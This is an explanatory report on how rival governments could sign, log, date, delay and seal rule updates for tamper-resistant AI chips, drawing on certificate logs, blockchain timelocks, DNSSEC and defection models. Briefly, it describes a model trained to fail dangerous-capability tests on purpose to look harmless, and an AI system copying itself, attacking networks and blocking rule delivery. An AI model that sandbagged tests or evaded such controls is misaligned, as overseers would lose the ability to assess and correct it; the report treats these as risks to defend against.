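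That solution is a group of witnesses, each of which follows the log and stores the last checkpoint it accepted. The specification *tlog witness* requires anyone who submits a new checkpoint to a witness to include a consistency proof from an earlier one. The witness then adds its own signature, called a cosignature. Another specification, *tlog cosignature*, recommends that users check a quorum of cosignatures before they trust an inclusion proof.

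One cosignature proves little. As a message on Sigsum's mailing list explains, it means only that this witness has not seen a split view, and a witness's first cosignature is trivial because the witness has nothing to compare it with. The assurance comes from having several independent witnesses, and the overlap formula shows how many. An honest witness will never back both trees, so a split view needs as many dishonest witnesses as the two quorums must share:

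| Witnesses | Cosignatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Missing witnesses that block all updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 15 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

If each approver ran one witness and chips required three cosignatures, A's witness could support a split view on its own by signing both trees. Requiring four would prevent that but let two approvers block everything. Adding ten witnesses run by neutral states or universities would protect better against both problems. These operators would need no say over the rules, since a witness checks only that the log has grown correctly.

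Public blockchains offer another shared reference. They descend from timestamping, and Bitcoin's founding paper cites the 1991 and 1992 work, according to Decentralized Thoughts. The blockchain check that Petrie and Aarne suggest for old training data could also date a ruleset. The log's operator would put each new root into a Bitcoin transaction. Removing it later would mean redoing the computing work behind that block and every block since. Because a block's hash is unpredictable, it can also serve as a rough beacon.

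Putting a log's root on a blockchain works better for dating the log than for preventing split views, because the operator could post two different roots. The approvers could agree to count only the first root of the day from a particular address, but a chip would need all the day's transactions to enforce this. The block headers alone, about 4 megabytes a year, would let a chip check that a root is on the chain, but not that it came first. Witnesses are simpler for a sealed chip to check, and the approvers can choose them.

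### What a chip can check offline

Almost all of this evidence can reach an air-gapped data centre on a memory stick or across a one-way link, because the chip never has to send a query. Four approvers' signatures, four quantum-resistant cosignatures and an inclusion proof in a log of a million entries would total about 43 kilobytes. The chip must already hold the public keys of the approvers, the log, the witnesses and the beacons.

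| Question | Can the chip tell offline? |
|---|---|
| Did four approvers sign this exact record? | Yes |
| Did they sign it after noon on 1 February? | Yes, if the record contains a genuine pulse from that time |
| Is the record in a log that enough witnesses have checked? | Yes |
| Does a newer ruleset exist? | Only if it entered the log before the latest checkpoint that the chip has received |
| Do other chips see the same log? | Only indirectly, by relying on the witnesses |

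The fourth question is the difficult one, because A could withhold every checkpoint that includes version 8 from its chips (a freeze attack). But witnesses can put the time in their cosignatures, so a chip with a trusted clock could stop work when its latest checkpoint is more than seven days old. A could then hide version 8 from its chips for a week at most. The approvers could also include the latest checkpoint in every operating licence, so one delivery would renew both.

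However, if the log or too many of its witnesses went offline for longer than the seven-day limit, chips everywhere would stop, even if nobody had issued a new rule.

### Logs already in use

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, is the largest precedent. Major browsers reject most certificates that lack evidence that they were logged. That evidence is usually only a log's signed promise to include the certificate, because a website cannot wait long for a new certificate. The cryptography engineer Valsorda explains that users of newer logs check proofs of inclusion instead and are better protected against split views, in which a log shows different contents to different users. AI chips should follow the newer model, since a rule update that governments have negotiated for months can be delayed an hour for logging.

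Experience with certificate logs also shows that a mistake in an append-only record can force its operator to close it. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency*, the status page of a small network operator, lists a log that the company retired after a bug in TesseraCT, a new log program, let in two incorrect entries. Correcting them would have broken the log's append-only guarantee, so IPng Networks closed it on 8 September 2025 and planned a replacement. The company had opened its first production log with TesseraCT 15 days earlier.

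Browsers coped because they accept many logs. If AI chips trusted only one log, closing it would block every update. The approvers would need at least two logs running on different software, and a way to authorise new logs with the same care as a change to the approver list. They would have a choice of software, since Transparency.dev's *Introducing TesseraCT* lists four programs besides TesseraCT that follow the same specification.

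Witnesses are less mature. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* argues for a shared group of witnesses that many logs could use. IPng Networks already runs two, but labels them "testing" and "staging". IPng promises to support the testing witness until December 2029 and to change its key every year. A chip stored for two years would not have the witness's current key, so chips would need signed updates to their witness lists too.

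The programming language Go offers a closer precedent for issuing one ruleset to everyone. Since 2019, Go's tools have by default checked the hash of each newly downloaded public package against a log run by Google. Two programmers who download version 1.2 of a package should therefore get identical files, even if the package's author wants to send one of them something different. Each programmer's computer also stores the log's last checkpoint and requires proof that entries have only been added since. The log shows that everyone gets the same code, but not that the code is safe.

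Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, adds attestation. It runs AI requests from iPhones on Apple's servers. Apple records the hash of every production software release in a public log, and a phone sends data only to a server that can attest to running one of those releases. The AI chips could use the same method, with E accepting an attestation from A's chips only if their ruleset was in the log. But Apple makes the phones and servers and also runs the log, and rival governments would not let one of them control all three.

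In all three systems, as with laptop updates, the check protects the device's owner. But in the secret-extension cheat, A signs the extension and also controls the chips that should reject it, so only the tamper protection around those chips stops A from removing the check.

### Signing hardware that counts

To prevent double signing, Aarne and Petrie suggest that each approver keep its private key inside a flexHEG guarantee processor, which would put a serial number or timestamp into everything it signed. The processor would store its earlier signatures and block any new one that conflicted with them. If A had signed version 8 to take effect on 1 March, its processor would not sign an extension of version 7 to 31 May. They leave the details to further research.

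Serial numbers would help even if the device couldn't recognise a conflict. If A's public signatures carried the numbers 40, 41 and 43, the others would ask to see number 42. A could hide an extension for a while by signing it straight after a public update, but the next public signature would reveal the gap. That could take three months if updates were quarterly, but a week at most if A's device also had to sign a licence every week. LMS, the hash-based signature scheme, already includes the number of the one-time key in every signature, although the format doesn't force a signer to use the keys in order.

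Backups complicate the idea, because an approver that keeps spare devices in case of loss could sign version 8 with one and the secret extension with another. Each device would record only its own signature, so neither would detect a conflict. To prevent this, either the devices would have to share a single counter, which is difficult if they are in separate vaults, or the chips would have to identify exactly which device was active.

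The devices would also be tempting targets, because A would have to break into only one to double sign, whereas evading the rules by tampering with AI chips would require defeating the protection on thousands of them. A would have the device in its own building and could take as long as it needed. If an extension takes three signatures, at least two approvers would have to break into their devices and double sign.

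A log does not require trusting an approver's hardware, but it exposes a conflict only after the approver has signed. Signing hardware could prevent the conflict, but a failure might leave no trace. The two work well together, and the log is the better place to start because its main parts already exist.

Neither would let A prove that it had never signed an extension. To do that, A would have to account for every copy of its private key since creating it, including backups and any copy a spy might have made. Petrie and Aarne call for evidence from devices, but that would not settle the matter, because A could fail to mention a device. The others would have more confidence if the key were generated inside sealed hardware that never releases it, provided they had been able to inspect the hardware first.

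With a complete log, A can show that the log contains no extension signed by A up to a given checkpoint. This is narrower than proving that A signed no extension at all, but much easier to check. An unlogged extension might still exist, but a chip that requires proof of logging would not accept it.

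## Can a rule be made to wait before it takes effect, or stay sealed until a date?

A public log shows everyone version 8 as soon as the approvers publish it, but if that version takes effect a minute later, E might find code that slows down its chips only once the chips are running it. A notice delay would give E time to inspect the code first. No published design for AI chips appears to specify such a delay, although Petrie and Aarne allow for one by letting the acceptance of an update depend on conditions besides signatures. The best-developed examples come from blockchains and the internet's address system.

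### Queue, wait, execute

Many blockchain projects run on smart contracts, which are programs that hold money and follow published rules. Whoever can change such a program could use a change to take the money. A *timelock* is a second program that holds back every change for a fixed period. Compound, a lending service, uses a well-known version:

1. **Queue.** The project submits an approved change with the time at which it may take effect. The timelock stores a hash of both.
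2. **Wait.** Compound's timelock requires at least two days and allows at most 30.
3. **Execute.** Once the time has come, somebody submits the change again. The timelock compares it with the stored hash and carries it out. If nobody does this within 14 days, the change lapses.

OpenZeppelin, which publishes free code for smart contracts, uses the same sequence. An operation is "Waiting" until its timer runs out, then "Ready", and finally "Done". OpenZeppelin's *Timelock API Reference* describes a version in which scheduling an operation also sets a date after which nobody can execute it. Without an expiry date, an approved change could be executed years later, after people had forgotten it.

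OpenZeppelin's *How to manage roles of a TimelockController* describes separate roles for queuing a change and executing it. Anyone can safely hold the executing role, because a queued change cannot be altered. A third role, the administrator, assigns the other two. A project may give an extra account the administrator role during set-up, but OpenZeppelin advises that account to renounce it promptly.

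The delay must also apply to changes that would shorten it, because otherwise the approvers could cut it to zero and then pass anything immediately. Maple Finance's *Governor Timelock*, the manual for one working system, describes applying the delay to certain changes to the timelock. On AI chips, a ruleset that shortened the delay would first have to wait out the existing delay.

A chip would also need the start time of the notice period. The approvers could write a false date into the record, and an owner could delay installing the file. The safest start time is when enough witnesses have signed and dated a log containing version 8.

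### What the wait buys

According to a comment in OpenZeppelin's code for *TimelockController*, the delay gives users time to leave before a potentially dangerous change. A depositor who dislikes the change can withdraw their money, but the owner of 20,000 AI chips has no comparable exit. The owner could finish a job early or move work to chips without guarantee processors, but would still have paid for hardware that the new rule restricts.

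Objections therefore matter more for chips than for deposits. Suppose A, B, C and D sign version 8 on 1 February, and a week later D's engineers find hidden code in it. If D can withdraw its signature during the notice period, only three signatures remain, which is too few for version 8 to take effect. This creates no new veto, since D and E could have blocked the update at the start by refusing to sign. But an owner who wanted version 8 could hide D's withdrawal from the chips, so a chip would need the complete log up to the end of the notice period before activating a ruleset.

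A delay does not guarantee that anyone will find an error before an update takes effect. In September 2021, Compound put into effect an update that had passed a public vote and the full delay. It contained a small error that let some users claim far too much of Compound's own currency, with about $80 million at risk at first. The delay then held up the repair. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, explained that nobody could switch the payments off because every change had to go through the same process, which took about seven days.

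Beanstalk, a blockchain project that issued a digital currency, had an emergency procedure that could execute a proposal as soon as it was a day old and had two-thirds of the votes. On 16 April 2022, an attacker submitted a proposal to hand over the project's reserves, along with another to donate money to Ukraine. The next day, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion through *flash loans*, which the borrower must repay within the same transaction. In that one transaction, the attacker used the money to acquire enough voting power, approved the proposal, took the reserves and repaid the loans. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept less than half.

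The proposal had been public for a day, but nobody who understood it stopped it. The wait also came too early. It ran before the vote, when the proposal looked as if it had no chance of passing, and there was no wait afterward. For AI chips, the notice period should start after the fourth signature, and each approver should have a team ready to recompile and test the firmware during that time.

### The internet's root key

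The internet's address system uses a delay to protect against a stolen key. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into network addresses, and an extension called DNSSEC adds signatures that lead back to a single root key. IANA, which maintains the internet's central registries, uses that key at ceremonies with trusted representatives of the internet community, usually four times a year, according to its *Root KSK Ceremonies*. Several people must therefore cooperate to produce a signature, but they guard one shared key, whereas rival approvers would each have their own.

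The servers that look up addresses, called resolvers, store the public half of the root key. A standard known as RFC 5011 lets them accept a new one automatically:

1. IANA adds the new key to a list signed with the old key.
2. A resolver that sees the new key starts a 30-day timer.
3. If a correctly signed list arrives without the new key in the meantime, the resolver abandons it and must start again.
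4. If the key is still on the list after 30 days, the resolver trusts it.

A thief who stole the old key could sign a list containing a false new key. But as Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) points out, the thief would have to keep control for more than a month before resolvers trusted the false key. During that time a single genuine list would reset the timer, and IANA could revoke the stolen key. Unlike a new key, a revocation takes effect as soon as a resolver receives it.

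IANA recently completed the second change of the DNSSEC root key. It generated the new key in April 2024 and planned to keep it on standby for nearly two years (*Update to DNSSEC trust anchors*, 2024). The key appeared in the DNS on 11 January 2025, and resolvers could begin to trust it on 10 February, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. Before the switch, ICANN, the organisation responsible for IANA, found that more than 95% of the resolvers that report their status had adopted the key.

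The switch went ahead on 11 October 2026. Four days later ICANN announced that the switch had gone to plan and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry. The old key stays on the list until it is revoked, which is due to happen on 11 January 2027. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* reported no known major outages. However, one administrator reported undelivered email on servers running older versions of Ubuntu, and one user had a router whose firmware contained only the old key.

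So even 21 months' notice did not reach every device. The router's owner can turn off signature checking, but the owner of a flexHEG chip could not. A chip that missed the update would lock down or fall back to the baseline ruleset until somebody delivered it. The approvers could watch how many chips had downloaded version 8 and postpone it if too few had. ICANN postponed its first key change from 2017 to 2018 because it could not tell whether enough resolvers were ready. Rival states could abuse this option, because any of them could delay a rule it disliked by telling its companies not to download it.

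### Ten minutes or fourteen days

A 14-day notice period is about 2,000 times as long as Dalrymple's ten-minute interval for emergency updates. There are at least three ways to deal with this conflict.

The simplest option is to keep one delay for every update and give up on emergency responses. Chips would not have to distinguish between kinds of update. But the delay would also apply to repairs, as it did at Compound. Once the notice was published, anyone could compare versions 7 and 8, find the flaw that version 8 fixes, and exploit it during the two-week delay.

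Another option is a fast path with a larger quorum. An update signed by all five approvers would take effect immediately, while one signed by four would have to wait. Any one approver, or the loss of a single key, could then block an emergency measure. Beanstalk's emergency procedure was this kind of fast path. Unlike Beanstalk's votes, the approvers' keys are not for sale, but attackers who compromised a signing tool used by all five would get the fifth signature as easily as the fourth and would avoid the inspection that might have caught them.

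The third option is the emergency cap described earlier, which any three approvers can impose for a week and which lapses unless a fourth signs. The same three could otherwise make the cap permanent by renewing it every week, so the chips should accept only one in any 90 days. Three approvers could then interrupt large training runs for at most 8% of the time. The cap should also have a minimum, perhaps 10^25 operations, because a cap of one operation would stop all training. A chip can check each of these limits by comparing a few numbers.

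The third option looks best for rival states, since a mistake or an abuse would end within a week and could not change the firmware. It does not help when the firmware has a security flaw, because a chip that can exceed the old cap can exceed the emergency cap too.

An emergency rule also has to reach the chips. If they keep working with a log checkpoint that is up to seven days old, a company could disconnect them just before the rule arrives and run them under the old rules for up to a week. Requiring a daily checkpoint would limit this to one day. Requiring one every ten minutes would mean 52,560 deliveries a year, and any break in communications longer than ten minutes would halt the chips. Dalrymple suggests broadcasting the rules through a data diode, but that would not prevent interruptions.

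How fast the response must be depends on the emergency. In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie considered whether a state could break the rules and do decisive damage before other states reacted. If verification were almost immediate, the state might have only hours, and they did not find it particularly plausible that it could do such damage in that time. On that view, daily checkpoints would be frequent enough for cheating by states. An AI system that was already copying itself or attacking computer networks might require a faster response, and it might also interfere with the delivery of the rule.

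### Which direction should be slower?

A mistaken loosening is harder to undo than a mistaken tightening. If the approvers raise the cap and a company trains a dangerous model, restoring the old cap will not delete the model. An unnecessarily low cap wastes chip time, but the approvers can raise it again.

Advance notice of a stricter cap also encourages operators to rush work through before it takes effect. In 14 days, a cluster of 20,000 chips could perform another 2.4 × 10^25 operations under the old cap. A cluster of 200,000 could perform 2.4 × 10^26, enough for two complete runs of 10^26 operations each. RFC 5011 follows the same logic by requiring resolvers to wait before trusting a key but not before distrusting one.

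The main objection is that an abusive rule would usually tighten the limits. If A wanted to hurt E's companies, it would restrict their chips, and E would need the notice period to find out. A sudden cut in the cap could also ruin a training run that was legal when it began.

It therefore makes sense to allow fast tightening only for the temporary emergency cap, which applies to every chip and has a floor. Permanent tightening, all loosening and any firmware change would wait 14 days. Firmware changes are included because a chip can check whether one cap is lower than another, but not whether new code is stricter than old code. Extending an existing ruleset would need no notice, since everyone has had time to study it.

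### The example from start to finish

These rules can be combined with the quorums described earlier, which require four signatures for an update and three for an extension. If each ruleset lasts exactly 90 days, version 8 expires on 30 May, a day earlier than in its original record.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 December | Version 7 takes effect, with a cap of 10^26 operations. |
| 1 February, 12:00 | A, B, C and D sign version 8, which contains a fresh beacon pulse and a cap of 5 × 10^25. |
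| 1 February, 12:40 | Witnesses confirm that version 8 is in the log. The notice period begins. |
| 1 to 15 February | All five approvers recompile and test the firmware. Owners can download it, but their chips will not activate it. |
| 15 February, 12:40 | The notice period ends. Signers can no longer withdraw. |
| 1 March, 00:00 | Version 7 expires and version 8 takes effect on every chip. |
| 20 March | A, B and C impose an emergency cap of 10^25 after an incident. |
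| 27 March | No fourth approver has signed, so the cap returns to 5 × 10^25. |
| 16 May, 00:00 | Last moment to log version 9 if it is to follow without a gap. |
| 30 May, 00:00 | Version 8 expires. |

If D finds a flaw on 8 February, the approvers have almost a week to log a corrected version that can still start on 1 March. If D doesn't find it until 20 February, version 8 will take effect with the flaw, and a correction logged that day can't replace it before 6 March. The four weeks between signing and enforcement also give the company in B's territory time to finish its run of 8 × 10^25 operations, which was half done. With 20,000 chips, it needs about 23 more days and can finish on 24 February without breaking any rule. Approvers would disagree about whether that is a fair transition or a loophole.

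The notice period leaves the approvers 76 of every 90 days to negotiate the next version. If they miss the deadline on 16 May, three of them can extend version 8.

### Puzzles that take time to solve

A notice delay postpones a rule that everybody can read, while sealing hides information until a later date. The tools for sealing all come from general cryptography, and no published proposal for AI chips appears to specify any of them.

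Rivest, Shamir and Wagner described the *time-lock puzzle* in *Time-lock Puzzles and Timed-release Crypto* (1996). It works as follows:

1. The sender multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, to get n, and chooses a starting number a and a number of steps t.
2. The sender computes b = a^(2^t) mod n, where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n, and uses b to hide the key to an encrypted message.
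3. The sender publishes everything except p, q, b and the key.
4. To find b, a solver starts with a and squares it t times, taking the remainder after each step.

Every squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers are no faster than one. The sender knows p and q and can therefore take a shortcut, replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). Take p = 11, q = 23, a = 2 and t = 10, so that n = 253. The solver's ten squarings give 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and 71. The sender divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 10 × 22 = 220, gets a remainder of 144, and computes 2^144 mod 253, which is also 71. The shortcut saves nothing with numbers this small, but in a real puzzle it replaces trillions of squarings with a few thousand multiplications.

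In 1999, Rivest set a puzzle of about 80 trillion squarings for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. He intended it to take 35 years, allowing for faster computers. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in April 2019 after running an ordinary desktop processor for about three and a half years. Another group, using a specially programmed chip, was then close to solving it after about two months.

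The special hardware was therefore about 21 times as fast as Fabrot's. If the approvers set a puzzle to take 90 days on a machine like his, that hardware could solve it in just over four days, and a government could probably build something faster. The delay also begins only when somebody starts computing, so the puzzle cannot guarantee a calendar date. And whoever created the puzzle can open it at any time.

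### Proving that time has passed

A *verifiable delay function*, which Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues defined in 2018, also requires a long series of steps, but it produces a proof that anyone can check quickly. One method, by Benjamin Wesolowski, uses the same repeated squaring. After the prover announces the result y = a^(2^t) mod n, a hash determines a random prime ℓ. Dividing 2^t by ℓ gives a quotient Q and a remainder r. The prover supplies π = a^Q mod n, and the checker confirms that

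π^ℓ × a^r = y (mod n).

This works because Qℓ + r = 2^t. The checker can find r quickly and needs only a few hundred multiplications for the rest. Nobody can be allowed to know the factors of n, because anyone who knew them could skip the wait. The participants must either destroy the factors after creating n or use a different mathematical structure that has no such secret.

These functions don't keep a rule secret, but they could enforce a notice delay on a chip without a reliable clock. Somebody would use the log checkpoint that first contained version 8 as the starting number, run the function on one fast machine for 14 days, and distribute the proof. A chip could then verify that the machine had done the required work since version 8 became public. Faster hardware would shorten the wait. The method also cannot make version 7 expire, because an owner who prefers the old cap would not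 deliver the proof to the chip.

### Encryption that a beacon opens

A randomness beacon can open a sealed message on schedule. The best-known example is drand, a public beacon run jointly by companies, universities and other organisations. Its fastest network publishes a new value every three seconds. Each value is a threshold signature on the current round number, so more than half of the members must help produce it. *tlock* (Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler, 2023) shows how to use a future signature as a decryption key.

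The method relies on a *pairing*, a function e that combines points on elliptic curves so that e(xA, yB) = e(A, B)^(xy). The beacon's members share a secret number s, and their public key is P = sG, where G is a fixed point. To seal a message until round 5,000, the sender does the following:

1. Hash the number 5,000 to a point H.
2. Choose a random number r and compute the mask e(H, P)^r.
3. Hide the message with the mask and publish the result together with rG.

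When round 5,000 arrives, the members publish their signature sH. Anyone can then compute e(sH, rG), which equals e(H, G)^(sr) and therefore e(H, P)^r, the same mask. Nobody has to solve a puzzle, and one signature opens every message sealed to that round.

Each of the three tools depends on a different kind of trust:

| Tool | Hides content | What determines the wait | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
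| Time-lock puzzle | Yes | Speed of the fastest solver | The creator opens it early, or nobody tries to solve it |
| Verifiable delay function | No | Speed of the fastest machine | Somebody knows the factors and fakes the wait |
| Beacon encryption | Yes | The beacon's schedule | Members collude to open it early, or the beacon shuts down |

The members could produce the future signature privately, so early opening would leave no trace. If the five approvers ran a beacon that needed three members, any three of them could read everything sealed with it. A large quantum computer could also calculate s from the public key and break a puzzle by factoring n.

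### What could be sealed

Test questions are the most plausible thing to seal until a date. Suppose version 8 requires every large model to pass a test for dangerous knowledge of biology. If the questions were public, a developer could train the model to fail them deliberately and appear harmless. The approvers could keep the questions secret without time-lock encryption, by encrypting them directly to the guarantee processors. Time-lock encryption adds disclosure afterwards. If the approvers also published a copy that opened on 30 May, E could then check whether the test had been biased against its models. The approvers would need new questions for each period, and E would learn of any unfairness up to 90 days late.

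Sealing could also protect backups of an approver's signing key. A thief who stole a copy sealed until 1 June could not use it before then, and the approver would have time to notice and replace the key. But if A lost its working key in March, it would also have to wait until June for its backup, and would miss the deadline for version 9. The internet's root key has a more flexible safeguard. Seven people hold parts of the key that unlocks its backups, and any five can restore it whenever they need to.

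A more ambitious use would be to share the models themselves. Aarne and Petrie discuss a rule under which a developer could not deploy a leading model until it had shared it with other states. They note that this is hard to enforce without a trusted third party. The beacon's members could act as that third party if the developer gave its rivals an encrypted copy that opened in six months. The developer's guarantee processors would have to attest that the file contained the real model, because the recipients could not inspect it before then.

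Unlike sealed test questions or backups, a rule in force while sealed would break Dalrymple's requirement that owners face only openly disclosed restrictions. The approvers could publish its hash in advance, but this would prove only that they had not changed the rule since, and E would already have been subject to it by the time it opened.

A repair for a security hole is the hardest case, because publishing it 14 days early shows attackers where to look. The approvers could review the repair in confidence and distribute it encrypted, to be opened on every chip at the same moment. E holds a key, so it could inspect the code before signing, but a smaller state without a key would have to install the repair before reading it.

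## Would such a system let rivals trust one another?

If everything described so far worked, E could check which four governments signed version 8, roughly when they signed it, and that its own chips received the same file as A's. It still couldn't tell whether the new cap is sensible, whether A has undeclared chips, or whether the hardware used to verify A's chips can be trusted. Rivals would have to settle these questions by other means, and how well they can do so affects whether chips should enforce the rules or only report what they compute.

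### What signatures cannot settle

A cap of 5 × 10^25 operations could carry four genuine signatures and still be too high for a dangerous new training method, or so low that it blocks harmless research. Aarne and Petrie point out that a chip enforcing rules entirely by itself would need a program that can decide whether any given computation is dangerous, although nobody yet fully understands the newest AI methods.

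Attestation also covers only the chips that an owner presents for checking. Suppose A owns 200,000 chips and declares 190,000. If the other 10,000 have no working guarantee processors, they could reach version 8's cap in 58 days, and the records would not show it. Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body keep a registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centres. They also expect national intelligence agencies to search for violations, as these agencies already do with nuclear weapons programmes. Where chips need operating licences, the approvers could refuse to license any that A reports as lost, but this would stop only chips whose protections are intact.

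Proving that the hardware is trustworthy is harder, because a chip with a hidden flaw can sign a false statement as easily as a true one. Aarne and Petrie suggest adapting existing open designs, such as the security chip OpenTitan, or designing new components together and making every participant justify each choice. If the rivals trust each other too little for that, each of two blocs could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. The sealed enclosures could also be nested, one from each bloc. A backdoor in one bloc's parts would then be useless without the other bloc's help, so countries outside both could trust the device as long as the blocs did not collude.

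Aarne and Petrie think this duplication might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. If a mismatch locks the device, either bloc could also halt the other's chips by making its own processor give wrong answers.

### Chips that enforce and chips that report

Supporters of flexHEG disagree about how much the chips should do. Ammann, in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, describes processors that block computations violating rules agreed by several countries. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes similar hardware but treats enforcement as optional. It compares verification to the odometer, which let used-car sellers prove how far their cars had been driven.

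Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement. In a *ruleset-based agreement*, version 8 is firmware that prevents the chips from exceeding its cap. In a *verification-based agreement*, version 8 is a promise between governments, and the chips only produce evidence about whether each government keeps it. Nothing physically stops A from breaking the promise, but the others can retaliate, most likely by abandoning the limits too.

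| What A does | If chips enforce | If chips only report |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to exceed the cap | The chips block the run | The run goes ahead and its report reveals the breach |
| Decides to leave | A must obtain other chips | A can leave the same day |
| Defeats its chips' protections | Its rivals stay bound by the cap | Its rivals can respond as soon as they find out |

If chips only report rather than enforce rules, public logs and provable dates are still useful, because every government must know which rule applied on which day. The mechanism for making old rulesets expire becomes much less important.

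Aarne and Petrie see advantages in enforcement. States that are powerful today but falling behind in AI might be tempted to use their military strength before they lose it, and a rule that nobody can abandon overnight gives them more lasting security. Chips that enforce the rules themselves could also, in theory, be sold freely without anyone tracking their use, though inspectors would still have to check for tampering.

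The two approaches can be combined. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could block certain especially dangerous kinds of training, and governments could exchange verifiable test results for other powerful models.

### When does cheating pay?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to estimate whether such agreements would last. Two states or blocs have an agreement, and each can either keep it or defect and restart the race to develop AI. The model uses four quantities:

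- U(C) is the value of keeping the agreement, which they set at 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race, compared with keeping the agreement.
- P(doom) is the chance that a race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a major war or the loss of control over AI.
- P(W|D) is a state's chance of winning the race if it defects first.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as zero. Defecting first is therefore worth U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) on average, and the agreement holds if

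U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

Aarne and Petrie take 1.5 as a reasonable value for U(W). It would be near 1 for a state that cared only about its current position, and might be between 2 and 10 for one that valued every extra resource equally. They set P(doom) at 10%, partly because the median respondent in a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The survey estimate allowed for the possibility of international cooperation, and they expect the risk to be higher without it.

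With these values, defecting is worthwhile only if the first defector has more than a 74% chance of winning, since 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.74. Aarne and Petrie think chips could reveal a breach quickly enough that the first defector would be very unlikely to have such a high chance.

The result is sensitive to how much a state wants to win. If U(W) is 2 and P(doom) stays at 10%, the threshold falls to 56%. Raising P(doom) to 33% brings it back to about 75%.

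If the danger is high enough, cooperation is worthwhile whatever a state's odds of winning. The published text puts this threshold at P(doom) above 1/U(W), but the inequality gives 1 − 1/U(W). The two agree only when U(W) is 2. For Aarne and Petrie's own value of 1.5, the correct threshold is 33%, not 67%, so their text understates the case for stability. For a state that values winning at more than 2, the text overstates it. If U(W) were 3 and P(doom) 40%, the text's rule would make cooperation stable at any odds, but a state with more than a 56% chance of winning would gain by defecting.

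### Testing the assumptions

The least realistic assumption is that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered by other humans than destroyed by AI, and that allowing for this would make defection "somewhat more tempting" in some cases. If the loser keeps a value of L, the agreement holds when

P(W|D) < (1 ÷ (1 − P(doom)) − L) ÷ (U(W) − L).

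The table gives the resulting thresholds for a loser left with nothing and one left with half of what it had under the agreement:

| U(W) | P(doom) | Threshold if the loser gets 0 | Threshold if the loser gets 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% | 55% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% | 61% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% | 41% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% | 66% |

In the third row, the threshold falls below 50%, so a state would prefer to race even if defecting first gave it no advantage. Detecting breaches faster could not change that. The effect can therefore be larger than "somewhat" implies, but only where governments badly want to win and see little danger in racing.

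The model also treats the danger as fixed. As Aarne and Petrie note, a state with a large lead could slow down and use some of that lead to work on safety. Suppose U(W) is 2 and P(doom) is 60%. Racing is then worth at most 0.8, so the agreement looks stable whatever a state's odds of winning. But a state that was sure of winning, and could use its lead to cut the danger to 40%, would expect a payoff of 1.2 from racing and would defect.

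Joining is a separate problem, because one side may already be ahead. Aarne and Petrie write that a state with an 80% chance of winning might still join, given plausible values. With their main values it would not, because racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, compared with 1 for joining. It would join if it put the danger above about 17%, or if its rival offered concessions worth more than the 0.08 difference.

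Finally, real breaches are rarely as clear as those in the model, which assumes that any detected defection ends the agreement. A government might refuse one inspection, or study how to break into its own chips without ever doing so. Rivals would need responses short of ending the agreement, such as demanding more intrusive inspections for a period.

### One state escapes and blocks the repair

The choice between enforcing and reporting affects the model mainly through P(W|D), the defector's chance of winning. If chips only report, a state that detects a breach can immediately use its own chips without restriction, which keeps that chance close to 50%. With enforcement, a state that has secretly found a way round the restrictions may gain a long lead while its rivals are still bound. Suppose, for illustration, that the defector's chance is 55% with reporting and 80% with enforcement. With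 Aarne and Petrie's main values, defecting is then worth 0.74 and 1.08 respectively, so only the reporting agreement holds.

Their main worry is a flaw that one state could exploit on a very large number of chips at once. Physical tampering would be slow and limited because engineers would have to open each sealed enclosure, but a firmware exploit might take effect across a whole country's data centres within hours.

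If updates need every approver's signature, E could exploit such a flaw to escape the cap and then refuse to sign the repair. To escape it too, A, B, C and D would have to break into their own chips, which they helped make as tamper-resistant as possible.

With a quorum of four, E would need an ally to block the repair, but even without one it would have 14 days' notice before the repair took effect. With 200,000 chips, it could perform about 2.4 × 10^26 operations in that time, nearly five times the cap on a single run. If E's chips then ignored the repair, the others could only lift their own cap and resume competing from behind E.

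All this assumes that somebody notices when E's chips stop enforcing the rules. Chips that enforce rules silently, as in the original flexHEG vision, would give no sign that they had stopped. The system therefore also needs reports from hardware that the same flaw does not affect.

Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on evidence would probably be more stable, provided that complying with it would deal with the risks that led to it. The main exception is when breaking the rules for a few hours could bring a decisive advantage.

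Evidence-only agreements have a different weakness, which Aarne and Petrie call a *compute overhang*. Participants keep large numbers of unrestricted chips, so they could all switch to the forbidden methods at once if the agreement collapsed. Aarne and Petrie suggest this danger might deter states from defecting. Such deterrence offers little protection against an unplanned collapse, for example after a false alarm.

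### Watching the cables instead of the chips

Evidence does not have to come from the AI chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes equipment that governments could add to existing data centres. One government, the verifier, wants to check work in a data centre that belongs to another:

1. A *network tap* copies the data passing along the cables between the servers. It hashes the data and signs the hashes.
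2. The verifier receives only the signed hashes. The owner keeps the data, or enough information to reproduce it exactly.
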